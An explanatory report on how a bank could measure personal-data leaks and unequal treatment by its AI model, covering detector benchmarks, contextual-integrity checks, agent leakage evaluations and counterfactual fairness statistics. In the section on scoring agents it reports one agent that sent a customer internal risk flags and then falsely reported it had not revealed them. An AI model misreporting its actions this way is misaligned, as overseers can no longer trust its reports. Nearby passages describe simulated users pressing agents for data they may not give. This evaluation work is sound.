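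Uppala tells engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%" outside finance, but these figures are the share of flags that are wrong (one minus precision). That share would probably be higher at the bank, because benchmark texts contain far more personal data than most conversations do.

The score also depends heavily on the type of data. In the English customer support set, F1 was 0.98 for email addresses and 0.92 for phone numbers, but only 0.39 for people's names and 0.30 for addresses. An overall score is therefore of little use to a bank that most needs to avoid leaking home addresses.

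The medical and legal rows use a dataset that Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025) introduced in *SPY*. Its labels cover only the person asking the question. If a patient names a doctor, Privacy Filter flags the name and the benchmark counts that as a mistake. De Bourcy and colleagues measured a token-level F1 of 54% on the same dataset, which rose to 96% after they trained the model on 10% of the dataset's training examples. OpenAI's announcement fairly presents this as quick adaptation to a new domain, but some of the gain must come from learning whose data the benchmark counts rather than from getting better at spotting names.

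Something similar may explain the results in other scripts. Uppala reports that Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.03 for Ukrainian and 0.04 for Farsi on a benchmark of names in encyclopedia and news text, and concludes that companies should avoid it for non-Latin scripts. On synthetic personal data, de Bourcy and colleagues measured 0.90 for Russian and 0.88 for Arabic. The two tests differ in material as well as language. Names in encyclopedias mostly belong to public figures, whom Privacy Filter is designed to ignore, and even in English it reached only 0.40 on that benchmark. Neither result shows how well it would work for a bank with Ukrainian-speaking customers, which would learn more by testing it on a few hundred labeled conversations.

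A few hundred labeled examples could also be enough to train a detector. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, to mark personal data without identifying its type. It began to outperform Privacy Filter at about 500 training examples on AI4Privacy, and at 100 on customer support text in French, German and Spanish. The scoring seems to favor XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala counted overlapping spans as correct for it but required exact matches from Privacy Filter. Still, most banks could label 500 examples in a few days.

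### Clues in another message

Often, only the surrounding words show that a number is personal data. De Bourcy and colleagues tested how much Privacy Filter depends on such clues, using more than a thousand short examples of each kind. The filter found 91.9% of phone numbers when the clue came first, as in "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571", 57.4% when the clue came after the number, and 31.8% when there was no clue.

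Suppose a customer asks which phone number the bank has on file, and the assistant replies with the digits alone. A detector given only the reply lacks the context that identifies those digits as a phone number. When the bank scans its logs, it should therefore include the customer's last message with each reply, even if it only wants to count personal data in the assistant's replies.

In another test, a speaker says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, chats about other things, and much later writes that marigold is 7281-0543-98217. The filter's recall fell as the distance between the two statements grew. De Bourcy and colleagues think its training data had too few such examples. Customers rarely invent code words, but many give an account number several messages after the assistant asked for it.

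Long conversations also contain a lot of harmless text. Hsu and Berlin cite PII-TRACE, a 2026 benchmark of multi-turn conversations with assistants, as showing that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag far too much in ordinary traffic. A fair comparison therefore has to measure detectors at the same rate of false flags.

### A comparison at the same false-positive rate

Hsu and Berlin ran such a comparison using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each type of identifier, they adjusted each detector until it wrongly flagged that type in at most 0.1% of the conversations. Then they measured how many identifiers each detector found in two synthetic benchmarks.

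Two of the competitors belong to the GLiNER family. These models take the category names as input along with the text, so an operator can search for "email" and later add "passport number" without retraining the model. NVIDIA's *Nemotron PII* describes a version that returns each item with a score, which the operator compares with a threshold. Pioneer's *GLiNER2-PII* describes another version, trained on 4,910 synthetic examples, and calls it the most accurate model available. However, Hsu and Berlin point out that the popular versions process the category names again with every text, so longer definitions make every scan slower.

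Hsu and Berlin's detector has 12 fixed categories and two classifiers. One reads the whole text and decides which categories are present. The other scores each token and marks the spans. The detector keeps a span only if both agree on the category. For "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", the token classifier might mark the digits as a card number, but the text classifier should find no card number, so the detector would discard the span.

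This arrangement, called a cascade, lets the token classifier use a low threshold, so it catches more real card numbers. On its own, the token classifier would then also flag many strings that only look like card numbers, but the text classifier filters out most of these. Hsu and Berlin think it is easier to decide whether a text contains a card number than to find exactly where the number starts and stops.

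The table shows recall on AI4Privacy at the 0.1% limit. The figure before the slash uses Hsu and Berlin's labels, and the figure after it uses the dataset's original labels. A dash means the detector's categories didn't match closely enough to compare.

| Type | Hsu and Berlin | NVIDIA GLiNER | GLiNER2-PII | Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 98% / 96% | 69% / 57% | 57% / 42% | – |
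| Social security number | 92% / 24% | 49% / 13% | – | – |
| Passport number | 97% / 74% | – | 83% / 20% | – |
| Phone number | 90% / 80% | 81% / 74% | 94% / 89% | 95% / 95% |
| Email address | 99.9% / 100% | 98% / 98% | 98% / 98% | 99% / 99% |

Hsu and Berlin's detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons across the two benchmarks when scored against their own labels. It also came first in 9 of 14 under the original labels, which it had never seen, so its advantage seems to come from more than training on the same definitions. It was weaker on phone numbers, where Privacy Filter did best, and in some languages. Of the card, social security and tax numbers that both sets of labels accepted, it found all of those in English but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. NVIDIA's model did worse in both.

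Most of the GLiNER models' misses were identifiers they detected but labeled as the wrong type. NVIDIA's model labeled the German card number above as a tax number, and GLiNER2-PII labeled it as a phone number. These errors are serious only if the bank treats the two types differently.

Speed may matter as much as recall when a detector has to process every conversation. On one graphics processor, Hsu and Berlin's detector handled about 60 texts a second and Privacy Filter about 6. If the bank's conversations are similar in length to those texts, a month's worth, one million, would take Hsu and Berlin's detector under 5 hours and Privacy Filter about 46. Both are fast enough for a metric, though Privacy Filter's median delay of 174 milliseconds per text could be a nuisance in a live guardrail.

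The 0.1% limit applies to each category separately, so it allows up to 1,000 false flags per category in a million conversations. With 12 categories, up to 12,000 conversations could be falsely flagged if the flags fall on different conversations, while the bank has 1,000 violations of all kinds. The limit comes from general ChatGPT conversations. Bank conversations contain far more account numbers, reference codes and amounts, so the bank would have to reset its thresholds using its own traffic.

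### When the labels change

The second figure in each cell of the table is often much lower than the first. On social security numbers, Hsu and Berlin's recall falls from 92% to 24%. The texts, detector, outputs and threshold are the same for both figures, and only the labels differ.

The reason is that AI4Privacy labels many strings whose type can't be inferred from the text. In "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", the dataset labels the string as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. In the five types where the two sets of labels disagree most, including card, passport and social security numbers, between 59% and 86% of the examples had only the original label. Words that name the type appeared in 54% of the examples with both labels, but in only 0.24% of those with just the original label. A detector that relies on evidence of the type in the text will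 miss almost all of the latter.

The new labels may still be wrong. Hsu and Berlin gave a sample of the disputed cases to two other language models, which agreed with the new labels 68% and 72% of the time. In some of the remaining cases, the format alone was enough evidence of personal data. One French sentence contains "756.0754.6599.08", which matches the format of a Swiss social security number, and a Swiss bank would certainly want to detect it.

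Labels can also leave things out. The Nemotron dataset labels web addresses but doesn't separately label the IP addresses inside them. NVIDIA's GLiNER found 99.5% of IP addresses under those labels, but only 72.1% after Hsu and Berlin added the embedded ones. NVIDIA had trained the model on the same dataset, so it had presumably learned to skip them too.

The lowest scores come from *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026), which merged ten datasets into one benchmark and tested eight detectors on it. The best detector, Presidio, had an F1 of 0.14. Jha takes this as evidence that detectors don't work outside the domain they were built for, but about a quarter of the test items (873 of 3,383) are tags from company accounts, such as revenue and total assets, which a personal data detector should ignore.

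Presidio's score of only 0.13 on email addresses also looks odd, because it found 95% of them in Zafar and Nowaczyk's messy text, and an email pattern is unlikely to fail that badly. The cause may be how the benchmark converts each detector's output into its own format, since it requires an exact match of both type and boundaries. *PIIBench* probably supports a narrow conclusion about merging datasets with incompatible labels, rather than the broader one that the bank should give up on detectors.

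Vendors' comparisons need the same scrutiny. Constantin (2026), in *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’*, reports on a Lisbon company whose model hides private data before an AI system reads it. The company says its model misses 8.3% of private data and Google's misses 59.5%, on a benchmark the company built. The difference could reflect better detection or a definition of private data that Google's tool was not designed for. A bank could find out by running both on its own conversations.

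### Language models as extractors

A general language model can also find personal data. The operator writes a prompt that lists the types of personal data and asks the model to return every item it finds, with its type. Models are often unreliable at counting characters, so a program searches the original text for each returned string to find its position. If the model has changed a character, the search fails. If the model doesn't return a proper list, the program gets no items.

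Zafar and Nowaczyk tested this method with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the same tidy and messy examples they gave Presidio. Overall it did better than Presidio, with an F1 of 0.92 on tidy text and 0.85 on messy text, compared with 0.82 and 0.76. It coped especially well with typos. The results by type are less even:

| Recall | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
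| Social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Card number | 90.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 54.3% |
| Phone number | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Email address | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Person | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Location | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |

Many of the misses behind the fall on card numbers, from 100% to 54.3%, are cards that Qwen found but labeled as social security numbers. One was 4788861015819951, which has sixteen digits and passes the Luhn check used for card numbers. A social security number has only nine digits, so a simple rule could have corrected the label.

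The same effect occurs with locations. Qwen labelled all of "6766 Felicia Shore Apt. 512 Ricebury" as an address, but the benchmark required the town to be labelled separately as a location. Zafar and Nowaczyk write that Qwen fails to detect 21.3% of the personal data in the messy set, and warn that data could go unmasked on that scale. The share actually exposed must be lower, because a card number masked under the wrong label is still hidden.

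However, Qwen failed completely on some of the messy examples. It produced unusable output for 14 of the 560, or 2.5%. At the bank, that rate would leave 25,000 conversations a month unscanned, so the software has to record each failure and try again rather than count it as a clean result. In other cases Qwen returned a valid but empty list, including for a slangy message that contained a full name and an email address.

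Detectors can also miss unusual names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tested language models on human names that resemble other things, such as "Versache", and found that the models can mistake them for something other than a person. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may also miss uncommon names and names that follow regional customs. Customers with rarer names could therefore get less protection, and the bank wouldn't see this in a recall figure for all names combined.

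Qwen2.5-3B is a weak model by current standards, and larger models do better on difficult text. In Uppala's tests, GPT-4o beat Privacy Filter on medical, legal and financial text but did worse on AI4Privacy, where it lost points for inexact boundaries. Models from late 2026 would probably do better than GPT-4o. Large models are still expensive and slow for this task, since one would have to read a million conversations a month to find personal data in what may be a small share of them.

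### Misses on the most sensitive data

A detector that finds 90% of personal data might miss city names, or it might miss medical conditions. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that distinguishes these cases by giving each item of personal data a sensitivity level. It contains 13,427 synthetic texts in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. The high level includes the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR, criminal offenses and dates of birth. Names, account numbers and addresses are medium, and facts such as a city or job title are low.

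Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 of the texts. Presidio found 23% of the low-sensitivity items but only 7% of the high-sensitivity ones. Its patterns cover things like card numbers and email addresses, but none covers a person's religion. Its overall F1 of 0.20 is poor, but that score does not show that Presidio did worst on the most sensitive data.

Unlike Presidio, the other four detectors each had their best recall on the high-sensitivity items. GLiNER found 42% of them, Privacy Filter 57%, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. In this test, then, only Presidio's average hid its worst misses. Much of Privacy Filter's 57% came from broad labels for identifiers and accounts, and it still had difficulty with religion, for which it has no category.

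*REDACT* also separates complete items from partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identifier. Presidio found 23% of complete items and 2% of partial ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. A bank's assistant often refers to a card by its last four digits, so a detector that handles only full numbers would miss much of what the bank's policy covers. The benchmark's third group is items already masked, such as "[NAME]". All the detectors did worse on complete masks than the language models did on partial items, but a bank is unlikely to want masks counted as exposed data.

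The sensitivity levels are uncertain. Two people checked 510 items by hand, and they disagreed substantially only on sensitivity. They agreed on it 90.5% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. The levels also differ from the bank's. *REDACT* puts a home address at the medium level, below a date of birth, while the bank treats giving a caller a stranger's address as a level 3 violation. To learn how many of its worst leaks a detector would miss, the bank would have to label its own examples and calculate recall separately for each level of its policy.

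## When is personal data in a reply or action a leak?

The bank cannot count leaks by detecting personal data alone, even with a perfect detector. Suppose 300,000 of its 1,000,000 monthly conversations contain personal data, and 300 of those contain a leak. The detector would flag all 300,000, including 299,700 without a leak, such as those in which a customer hears her own balance. The bank also has to know where each item of personal data came from, whom it describes, who received it and why.

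### Four comparisons for each item

Such a check is based on contextual integrity, a theory that *IDP-Bench* (2026) credits to Nissenbaum (2004). Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of a flow: the person the data is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the sender may pass it on. All five have to fit the norms, so changing only the recipient can make a flow improper, as when a clinic sends a test result to the patient's employer instead of the patient.

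At the bank the sender is always the assistant, and the detector already reports the type of data and its span. The bank then has four things to establish about each item:

1. The source is where the assistant got the item. Software can search the logged tool outputs and the customer's own messages for the same string. The matching field also shows whether customers may see the item at all, since bank records contain internal notes.
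2. The subject is the person the item describes, usually the customer whose record it came from.
3. The recipient is whoever gets the item. For a reply this is the customer who logged in, and for an email it is the address in the tool call.
4. The need is whether the customer's request requires the item.

Suppose two customers of the bank are called Maria Lopez. Each logs in and asks where her new card will go, and both times the assistant looks up the name and opens record 5521.

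| | Permitted reply | Forbidden reply |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "Your new card will go to 14 Mill Lane" | "Your new card will go to 14 Mill Lane" |
| Source | Address field, record 5521 | Address field, record 5521 |
| Subject | Customer 5521 | Customer 5521 |
| Recipient | Customer 5521 | Customer 8830 |
| Need | Yes, she asked for her address | No, she needs her own address |
| Result | No violation | Leak, level 3 |

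The two replies are identical, so a detector can't distinguish them from the text alone. Comparing the record number with the login reveals which one is a leak, and this check is fast enough to use as a guardrail.

The rule has gaps. It treats whoever logs in as the customer, so it will pass a reply to a fraudster who has stolen a customer's password. It also needs exceptions for data about more than one person, which *IDP-Bench* tests. A customer's list of payments names the people she paid, so a strict rule that the subject must be the recipient would flag every bank statement. Finally, some items match no source. The assistant may have reworded an address, in which case a looser search could find it, or it may have made the address up.

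Judging whether personal data is needed is harder to automate than finding it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which may be appropriate for arranging a delivery but not in a request for product support. *PII-Bench* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can make this kind of distinction, using 2,842 samples that each mark which personal data a user's query requires. The models were adequate at finding personal data but poor at judging whether the query needed it, especially when the text described several people. The study was about what to mask in users' prompts, so the results may not carry over exactly to an assistant's replies.

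An unneeded item usually does little harm if the recipient is the person the data is about. Including a customer's own date of birth in a reply to them about transfer fees is careless, but nobody learns anything new. Whether the item is needed matters more when the data goes to someone else. A courier who delivers bank cards has a legitimate role and needs the customer's address, but not the account balance. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) likewise treats sharing as appropriate only if the recipient's role is legitimate and the context calls for the information.

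### Assistants that act

An assistant that sends emails or edits files can leak personal data in more ways than one that only replies. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that operate computer applications, distinguishes three kinds of leak. The agent may include data stored alongside what it needs, share too much because the request was vague, or fail to adjust what it shares to the recipient. If a customer asks the bank's assistant to "send my landlord proof of income", sending a year of transactions would be the second kind.

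Such leaks are common in tests. *AgentCIScope* (2026) gave 12 agents 936 workplace tasks, and leakage in a single run ranged from 32.5% to 94.4% across agents. Average leakage was 17.1% for credit-card information and 29.4% for social security numbers, but 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Rules work best for detecting card and social security numbers, so a metric that relies on them would mostly cover the data these agents leaked least. Repeating each task five times raised leakage by 4 to 19 percentage points. The bank's assistant will handle the same request thousands of times, so one test run without a leak is weak evidence that it won't leak in use.

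The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea examined the problem in more detail in June 2026. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave three agents 12 ordinary tasks, such as processing a refund, booking a flight and writing to a new employee. There was no attacker, and a language model played the user. Each institute designed six of the tasks, and each ran all 12 in its own test environment, ten times per agent. They sorted the failures into five kinds:

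- Data awareness: the agent mishandles something sensitive in itself, such as a password.
- Audience awareness: it gives information to the wrong person or posts it in the wrong place.
- Policy compliance: it breaks an explicit rule about handling data.
- Data minimization: it retrieves or shares more than the task requires.
- Access boundaries: it opens records or systems outside the task.

An agent can commit the last of these without disclosing anything. If the bank's assistant opens a stranger's record and then answers correctly from the right one, the mistake appears only in the log of tool calls, so checking the reply won't catch it.

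Each task had 5 to 15 yes/no criteria, some for correctness and some for safety. The institutes made these as factual as possible. For example, they asked whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software) rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". The bank could similarly ask whether a reply contained an address from any record other than the recipient's.

An LLM judge then applied the criteria to the whole run, including the tool calls. If a criterion concerned an email, the judge read what the agent had passed to the email tool, because the agent's closing message might not mention the leaked data. The closing message can also be false. In one refund task, the agent worked out that it must not tell the customer about the internal risk flags on her profile, sent her a message listing them, and then reported that it had not revealed them. A judge relying on that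 report would have recorded a safe run. The example also shows why the source of the data matters. The flags described the customer who received them, so comparing the data's subject with its recipient would have found no problem.

Tool calls also record where a message went. In a few runs of a task about new employees, the agent guessed an email address instead of looking it up, and sent the message to "angsana.com" when the company's domain was "angsanacapital.com". The outgoing employees' files in that task contained passwords and health information. A guessed address matches no source, so the bank could apply the source comparison to recipients as well as to the data the agent sends them.

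### Scores, and criteria that nobody tested

None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks. The highest rate was 58.3% of runs, for Model B on Singapore's tasks in Singapore's environment. Its rate on the same tasks was 35.0% in Korea's environment, so a vendor's score may reflect the test setup as much as the assistant.

The table shows the Korean institute's results on the six tasks it designed.

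| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness criteria met | 90.2% | 84.5% | 74.2% |
| Safety criteria met, out of those tested | 83.8% | 91.2% | 80.2% |
| Safety criteria never tested | 4.6% | 8.6% | 19.1% |
| Runs that met every tested safety criterion | 40.0% | 52.9% | 38.0% |
| Runs fully correct and fully safe | 20.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |

Scores per criterion look much better than scores per run. These tasks had about six safety criteria each, and an agent that meets each one 84% of the time will meet all six only about 35% of the time if its failures are independent. Meeting the other five criteria doesn't help a customer whose address reaches a stranger, so the bank should report the share of whole conversations or actions that were safe.

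An agent could also complete a task correctly but unsafely. In a customer-service task, the simulated customer pressed the agent for the names and prices of the company's suppliers, which the agent was not allowed to give. In Singapore's environment, Models A and C met every correctness criterion in every run of this task, but none of those runs was fully safe. The supplier information was commercial rather than personal, but a caller could press a bank's assistant for another customer's details in the same way.

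The third row of the table covers criteria that the agent never reached. For example, an agent that fails to send an email can't leak anything in it. Baek and colleagues marked such criteria "not applicable" (NA), left them out of the safety score and reported their share separately. Model C had 350 safety criteria across its runs. It met 227, failed 56 and never reached the other 67. Counting those 67 as safe would reward Model C for failing at the task, raising its score from 80.2% to 84.0%, almost level with Model A's 84.6% on the same basis. Leaving them out is fairer but still involves a guess, because the agent might have done worse on the steps it didn't reach. If Model C had failed all 67, its score would have been 64.9%.

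The bank faces the same problem in live traffic. If an update stops its assistant from retrieving addresses for a week, address leaks will fall to zero and a chart of the leak rate will show an improvement. Dividing leaks by the number of conversations in which the assistant retrieved an address would avoid this misleading result, because the rate for that week would be undefined.

Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. Many disagreements were about steps that had gone wrong earlier in the run. In one, an agent had to summarize a list of software issues and remove sensitive data, but it read only the titles. The judge called this safe because no sensitive data appeared in the summaries. The human reviewer marked it "NA" because the agent had never opened the text that contained the data.

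### Warnings that look like refusals

A leak metric can also go wrong because of the order in which a program runs its checks. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 500 images of sticky notes, each with an invented item of personal data such as a password, a date of birth or a social security number. The user claimed to have written the note, said the handwriting was illegible and asked the model to read it.

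Claude 4 Sonnet, an older model from Anthropic, copied out the item in full for 372 of the 500 images (74.4%). In 331 of those replies it added a caution, such as advice to be careful about sharing social security numbers. Wang and colleagues' program searched for the item first and counted any reply that contained it as unsafe, whatever else the reply contained. They calculate that a program that searched first for refusal language would have misclassified many of these cautions as refusals and reported a leakage rate of about 28%.

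The mistake could also distort comparisons. Claude 4 would have appeared safer at 28% than GPT-5.2 at 38.2%, although the same program might have lowered GPT-5.2's figure too. A developer could also reduce the reported rate by training a model to add more warnings while it disclosed just as much. The bank should therefore search for the data itself, which is fairly easy because its logs contain the values the assistant retrieved.

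Wang and colleagues' method, by contrast, misses partial disclosures. It removes spaces, hyphens and parentheses and then requires an exact match, so it counted a social security number with some digits missing as safe. For this reason, they describe their leak rates as a lower bound.

Whether these disclosures were leaks is debatable. The user supplied the image, so the source and the recipient were the same person, and a bank's assistant that reads a customer's own letter back to her is working as intended. But the same reply would help a thief who had photographed a colleague's note. The model can't distinguish these cases, and how often it disclosed the data depended heavily on the user's story. On a subset of 96 images, Claude 4 disclosed the item 86.5% of the time when the user claimed to have written the note and 38.5% when the user claimed to need the records for compliance. The 74.4%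 therefore measures how often the model copied out sensitive data under one particular story, and doesn't estimate how often it would leak data in deployment.

### Details that identify someone together

Some leaks come from a combination of details, none of which a detector would flag on its own. Suppose a bank has 2,000,000 customers, and an unverified caller asks its assistant about "the person who keeps paying me by mistake". In one reply the assistant mentions the payer's town, where 4,000 of the customers live. In a later reply it mentions the payer's year of birth, which leaves about 60 people, and then the payer's employer, which leaves one.

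A detector for this has to combine details from across the conversation, separately for each person. If a caller gives her own year of birth and her husband's employer, a system that pools them will describe a person who doesn't exist. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2026) presents a system that keeps a separate record for each person mentioned. It extracts details with patterns and trained models, and raises an alarm once the details in one record could together identify someone. On 184 synthetic conversations, its alarm was off by 2.4 turns on average, compared with 5.5 turns for simply accumulating everything. An alarm two turns late may still be useful for counting leaks, but as a guardrail it could come after the caller already has the last detail.

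That system tracks what people reveal in a conversation. To track the assistant's own replies, the bank could keep a list for each customer of the details the assistant has given or confirmed to anyone else. The list should include confirmations because "Yes, that's right" contains no personal data but can confirm a caller's guess. It should also cover several conversations, since a caller can hang up and start again. The list would add to the personal data the bank stores, so the bank would have to restrict who can read it and delete it after a time.

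A detector that reads only the first few thousand words of each conversation could miss a large part of the personal data in it. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) analyzed 100,342 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and found private data in 8,131 of them. In the longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. Users made these disclosures and chose to share the conversations, so the pattern at a bank may differ.

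### Exposures outside the conversation

Personal data can also leak without appearing in any reply. In April 2026, an employee of Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, asked an AI tool to write a program that would send marketing emails in batches. The employee didn't tell it to hide the recipients from each other. The program addressed each email to 1,000 customers, so every recipient could see the other 999 addresses. In total, the company exposed more than 95,000 addresses.

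*Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) describes what Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission called the first AI-related data breach reported to it. The commission attributed the breach to human error rather than a fault in the AI tool that wrote the email program, and noted that no AI system had processed the addresses. A scan of the tool's reply would have found only code. The employee tested the program by checking the activity logs, which showed that the emails went out, but did not open a test email. In September the commission accepted an undertaking from the company that includes testing with dummy accounts and automatically blocking mass emails with several addresses in one field. Because the block checks recipients, it works whether a person, a program or an assistant sends the email.

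Personal data can also leak from storage. In October 2026, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, reported that 302.ai, a service that connects customers to models from several AI companies, had left 17.6 million files in a storage area that anyone could open. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth, and logs from one manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had downloaded the files, which went offline after the researchers contacted 302.ai.

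Every reply in those logs could have passed the four comparisons when the chatbot sent it. A home address that was safe in a conversation with its owner became available to strangers because of how a supplier stored the file. Opting out of storage may not protect customers from this. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that in November the security firm Dragos found that cloud systems of the Chinese AI company MiniMax had exposed users' confidential data, even when they had opted out of having it stored.

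The bank's own logs carry this risk too. Detailed records of messages and tool calls help the bank count leaks, but they also make an exposure worse. If the bank or a supplier left a month of logs open, strangers could read all 1,000,000 conversations, and the violation rate would still be 0.1%. To find that kind of exposure, the bank needs to test regularly who can open the storage, including the storage that suppliers run.

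## How can bias be detected when each reply looks acceptable on its own?

Bias may show only when reviewers compare replies. For example, a bank's assistant might offer a fee waiver to only one of two customers who make the same request. Replies also vary by chance, so the bank needs many such comparisons. By contrast, reviewers can confirm a leak of personal data from one conversation and the records behind it.

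### Biased wording and unequal treatment

Some bias is visible in a single reply. If a bank's assistant tells a customer, "People from your country rarely get this card," it is making a claim about a group. A classifier trained on hateful or stereotyped language can flag that reply, as can an LLM judge with a written criterion. The bank then counts one violation for that conversation.

Unequal treatment is a difference in what similar customers receive. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) separate tests of how a model describes or judges other people from tests of how it treats its user. They point out that a model could pass every test of how it describes people and still give more hesitant career advice to users whose names suggest they are women. A wording classifier would also miss this, because hesitant advice contains no offensive words.

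People can overlook unequal treatment even when they see the comparison. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play members of different groups, then asked 500 US adults which differences in the agents' choices most deserved a bias review. In one scenario, agents playing women were more likely than agents playing men to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, while another found it realistic. A reviewer at the bank might similarly accept a pattern because it matches a stereotype.

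### How a counterfactual test works

A counterfactual test repeats a request with only one attribute of the person changed, such as the name, and compares the replies. The bank could test fee waivers like this:

1. Define the outcome. Here, the reply either offers to waive the fee or it doesn't.
2. Collect requests where the attribute should make no difference, such as "Can you refund Tuesday's overdraft fee?"
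3. Choose several names for each group, since any one name may suggest an age or a social class as well.
4. Send each request in two new conversations, one with a name from each group. Keep the wording, account history and settings the same.
5. Send some of the requests several more times with the same name, to measure how much the replies vary by chance.
6. Count the pairs in which only the first name gets the waiver, and separately the pairs in which only the second name does.

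It is easy to change too much in the fourth step. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) includes an altered call in which "monica" becomes "dmitri volkov", which changes the apparent gender and nationality and adds a surname. If the system then scored the call differently, nobody could tell which change was responsible. Changing too little is also a problem. Another example replaces "sir" with "ma'am" throughout, because a leftover "sir" would contradict the new gender.

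### How much replies vary by chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an assistant may offer a customer a waiver one day and not the next, even if the request is identical. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in an AI agent that makes clinical decisions. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented patients, changing nothing between runs, and recorded six yes/no decisions each time. On average, two runs on the same patient disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

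Suppose an auditor changes each patient's race and 8% of the agent's decisions change. If about as many decisions change when the race stays the same, the 8% may not be a sign of bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues call this second rate the instability floor.

Turning off the randomness doesn't always make answers consistent. Most models have a temperature setting that controls randomness, and at zero the model should always pick its most likely next word. At zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer stopped giving conflicting answers, but a model hosted by another company still did so 2.3% of the time. Either way, the bank should test its assistant at the setting customers get, because a different setting can produce different decisions.

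The opposite mistake is to treat a low flip rate, the share of pairs in which the outcome changes, as evidence of fairness. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that the assistant offers a waiver to the first and second name for a given request. The expected flip rate is

*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁)

If both customers have a 10% chance of getting the waiver, the flip rate is 18%, all of it random. If the chances are 10% and 20%, the second customer is twice as likely to get the waiver, and the flip rate is 26%. But repeated runs with the same name would flip 18% of the time for the first name and 32% for the second, which averages 25%. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the flip rate always exceeds this average by the square of the gap between the two chances. Here the gap is 0.10, so the excess is only 0.01, or one percentage point, and an auditor who looked only at the flip rate could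 easily miss it.

### Testing the direction of the differences

The direction of the flips is much more informative. Random variation should favor each name about equally often, while bias favors one of them. Suppose the bank sends 2,000 pairs of requests and gets these results:

| | Second name gets waiver | Second name gets no waiver |
|---|---|---|
| First name gets waiver | 400 | 60 |
| First name gets no waiver | 30 | 1,510 |

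The first name gets a waiver in 460 pairs (23%) and the second in 430 (21.5%), a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The 1,910 pairs with matching outcomes don't contribute to the gap, so McNemar's test uses only the other 90. If the names made no difference, each of those 90 would be equally likely to favor either name, like a coin toss, and about 45 would favor each. With *b* pairs favoring the first name and *c* favoring the second, the statistic is

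(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

A statistic of 10 or more would occur by chance in only about 2 of 1,000 such tests (p ≈ 0.002). The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 0.6 to 2.4 percentage points, so the bank can be fairly sure that the gap exists but less sure of its size.

If the 90 pairs had split 45 to 45, the flip rate would still be 4.5% but the statistic would be zero. Repeated runs with a single name would probably not have revealed the gap either, because a gap of 1.5 points on every request would add only its square, about 0.02 points, to the flip rate.

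The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the bank wrote 500 requests and tried four pairs of names on each, it would have 2,000 pairs but only 500 independent requests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had four pairs of candidates for each job posting, so they calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings rather than single pairs.

McNemar's test can also miss biases that cancel out. If the assistant favors one name on overdraft fees and the other on card fees, the totals may balance, so the bank should also look at each kind of fee separately.

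Even a clear result doesn't show which replies were biased, because some of the 60 pairs that favored the first name did so by chance. The bank therefore can't add these cases to its count of conversations with a violation. It has to report the gap as a separate metric, with its confidence interval.

### OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI ran the first large test of this kind on real conversations. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and defines "first-person fairness" as fairness toward the person using the chatbot, as opposed to someone like a job applicant whose résumé it reads. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of that user's chats, mostly because it had stored the name earlier.

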